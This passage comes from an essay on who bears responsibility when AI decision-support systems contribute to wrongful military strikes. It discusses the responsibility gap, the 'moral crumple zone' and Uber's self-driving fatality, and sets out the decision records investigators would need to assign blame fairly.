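The idea that machines could leave nobody responsible is older than current AI-DSS. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people have traditionally held a machine's maker or user responsible because that person could control and predict what it did. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither could foresee. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible for this behaviour, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

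Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmer may have warned about the system's limits and cannot control what an autonomous machine chooses. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

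When a person chooses every target that the force attacks, there is always someone to name as responsible. But if the operator cannot recognise that a recommendation conflicts with the rules of engagement, the person named does not deserve the blame. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) similarly objects to the view that AI decision-support systems are harmless aids, and examines how bias, system errors and speed can distort accountability.

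Critics reply that there is no responsibility gap, because commanders chose the arrangement. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Commanders decide whether and where to use the weapon, and under what limits. This reply works well for version 2, in which the AI-DSS found a real military vehicle, as its designers intended, and the force failed to deliver an order to the person who needed it. The case does not depend on a machine having learned something unpredictable.

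The reply is weaker when many people share responsibility. Coco describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, companies, soldiers and political leaders all contribute to an outcome, and a "problem of many things", in which large and varied datasets influence it in ways that no individual knows about or controls. The commanders who "chose the arrangement" may be forty officers who each made a small, defensible choice over ten years. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that lawyers should stop looking for human control at one fixed point and consider the whole life of a system, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after use. That describes the facts well, but it gives investigators many more people to question.

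*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes a different view, held by Kevin Jon Heller, that accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are larger than those that exist with human soldiers, who also make honest mistakes that nobody treats as crimes. The article replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps cannot be cleanly compared.

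Heller's comparison is useful for a single strike. If a human analyst had recommended the vehicle in version 2, the operator would have been just as unaware of the amendment and just as hard to blame. The comparison changes when a force uses an AI-DSS to approve ten times as many strikes, because the same rate of blameless errors then produces ten times as many errors.

### The moral crumple zone

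The operator may also get too much blame. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and in Elish's account the operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

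In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but dropped their investigation of Uber. The lawyer Marta Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible instead of the programmers. The case is an imperfect example, since Vasquez was reportedly watching a video on her phone. But Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a car drive itself for hours, which people are bad at doing.

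A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same case. The operator in version 2 may receive a reprimand for breaching the ROE, and the unit may then close the file without anyone asking why there was no briefing. Someone has formally been held to account, but the next operator on the same shift pattern is just as likely to miss an amendment.

Investigators could avoid blaming an operator who could not have seen the conflict by starting with the chain of command, which the Pentagon also holds responsible. But many will find it easier to start with the operator, whose name is on the approval.

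### What investigators would need to know

To assign responsibility fairly, investigators have to reconstruct what each person could have known and done. Suppose that in version 2 headquarters issued the amendment at midnight, the unit's server received it at 02:10, the operator's shift began at 06:00 without a briefing, and the operator approved the strike at 06:41 after 50 seconds. Investigators would first ask why there was no briefing, but if they had only the record of the approval, they would ask why the operator was so quick.

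| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, with the software version and the sources and dates of its data | Whether the error came from the software, the data or neither |
| The complete ROE in force at that minute | Whether there was a conflict, and who could have approved the strike |
| When each message arrived and who opened it | Whether the operator could have known the rule |
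| What the screen showed, including warnings and anything the operator had to scroll to see | Whether the conflict was visible |
| The time spent on this recommendation, and the number handled that shift | Whether the operator had a fair chance to check |
| Staffing plans, targets for output and earlier complaints | Who knew about the shortage of time |

The force has to keep past versions of the ROE, because otherwise it cannot tell later what the rules were at 06:41. It also has to save an image of the operator's screen at the moment of approval. Without it, if someone corrects the database after the strike, reopening the file will show a school where the operator saw a barracks, and the operator will look reckless.

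Review time is the easiest record to misread. An operator who kept a recommendation on screen for a minute may have been checking it carefully or talking on the telephone about something else. If operators learn that investigators look at this figure, some will wait longer before clicking without checking more thoroughly. Review time is better evidence of workload across a whole shift than of one person's attention to one strike.

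Incomplete records can also shift blame onto the operator. If a log stores only the operator's name and the time of approval, it identifies only the person with the least power over the outcome. The record should also name the people who set the confidence threshold and the number of recommendations per shift, and those who distributed the amendment.

Even complete records are of little use to outsiders who cannot see them. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the US Defense Department had issued no official statement on the Minab strike more than four months later. A force that investigates itself also has reasons to blame one operator rather than its own staffing plan. An inspector from outside the chain of command, with the necessary clearance, could compare past approvals with the rules in force at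 the time. The inspector could then publish the number of breaches and their causes without revealing the rules.
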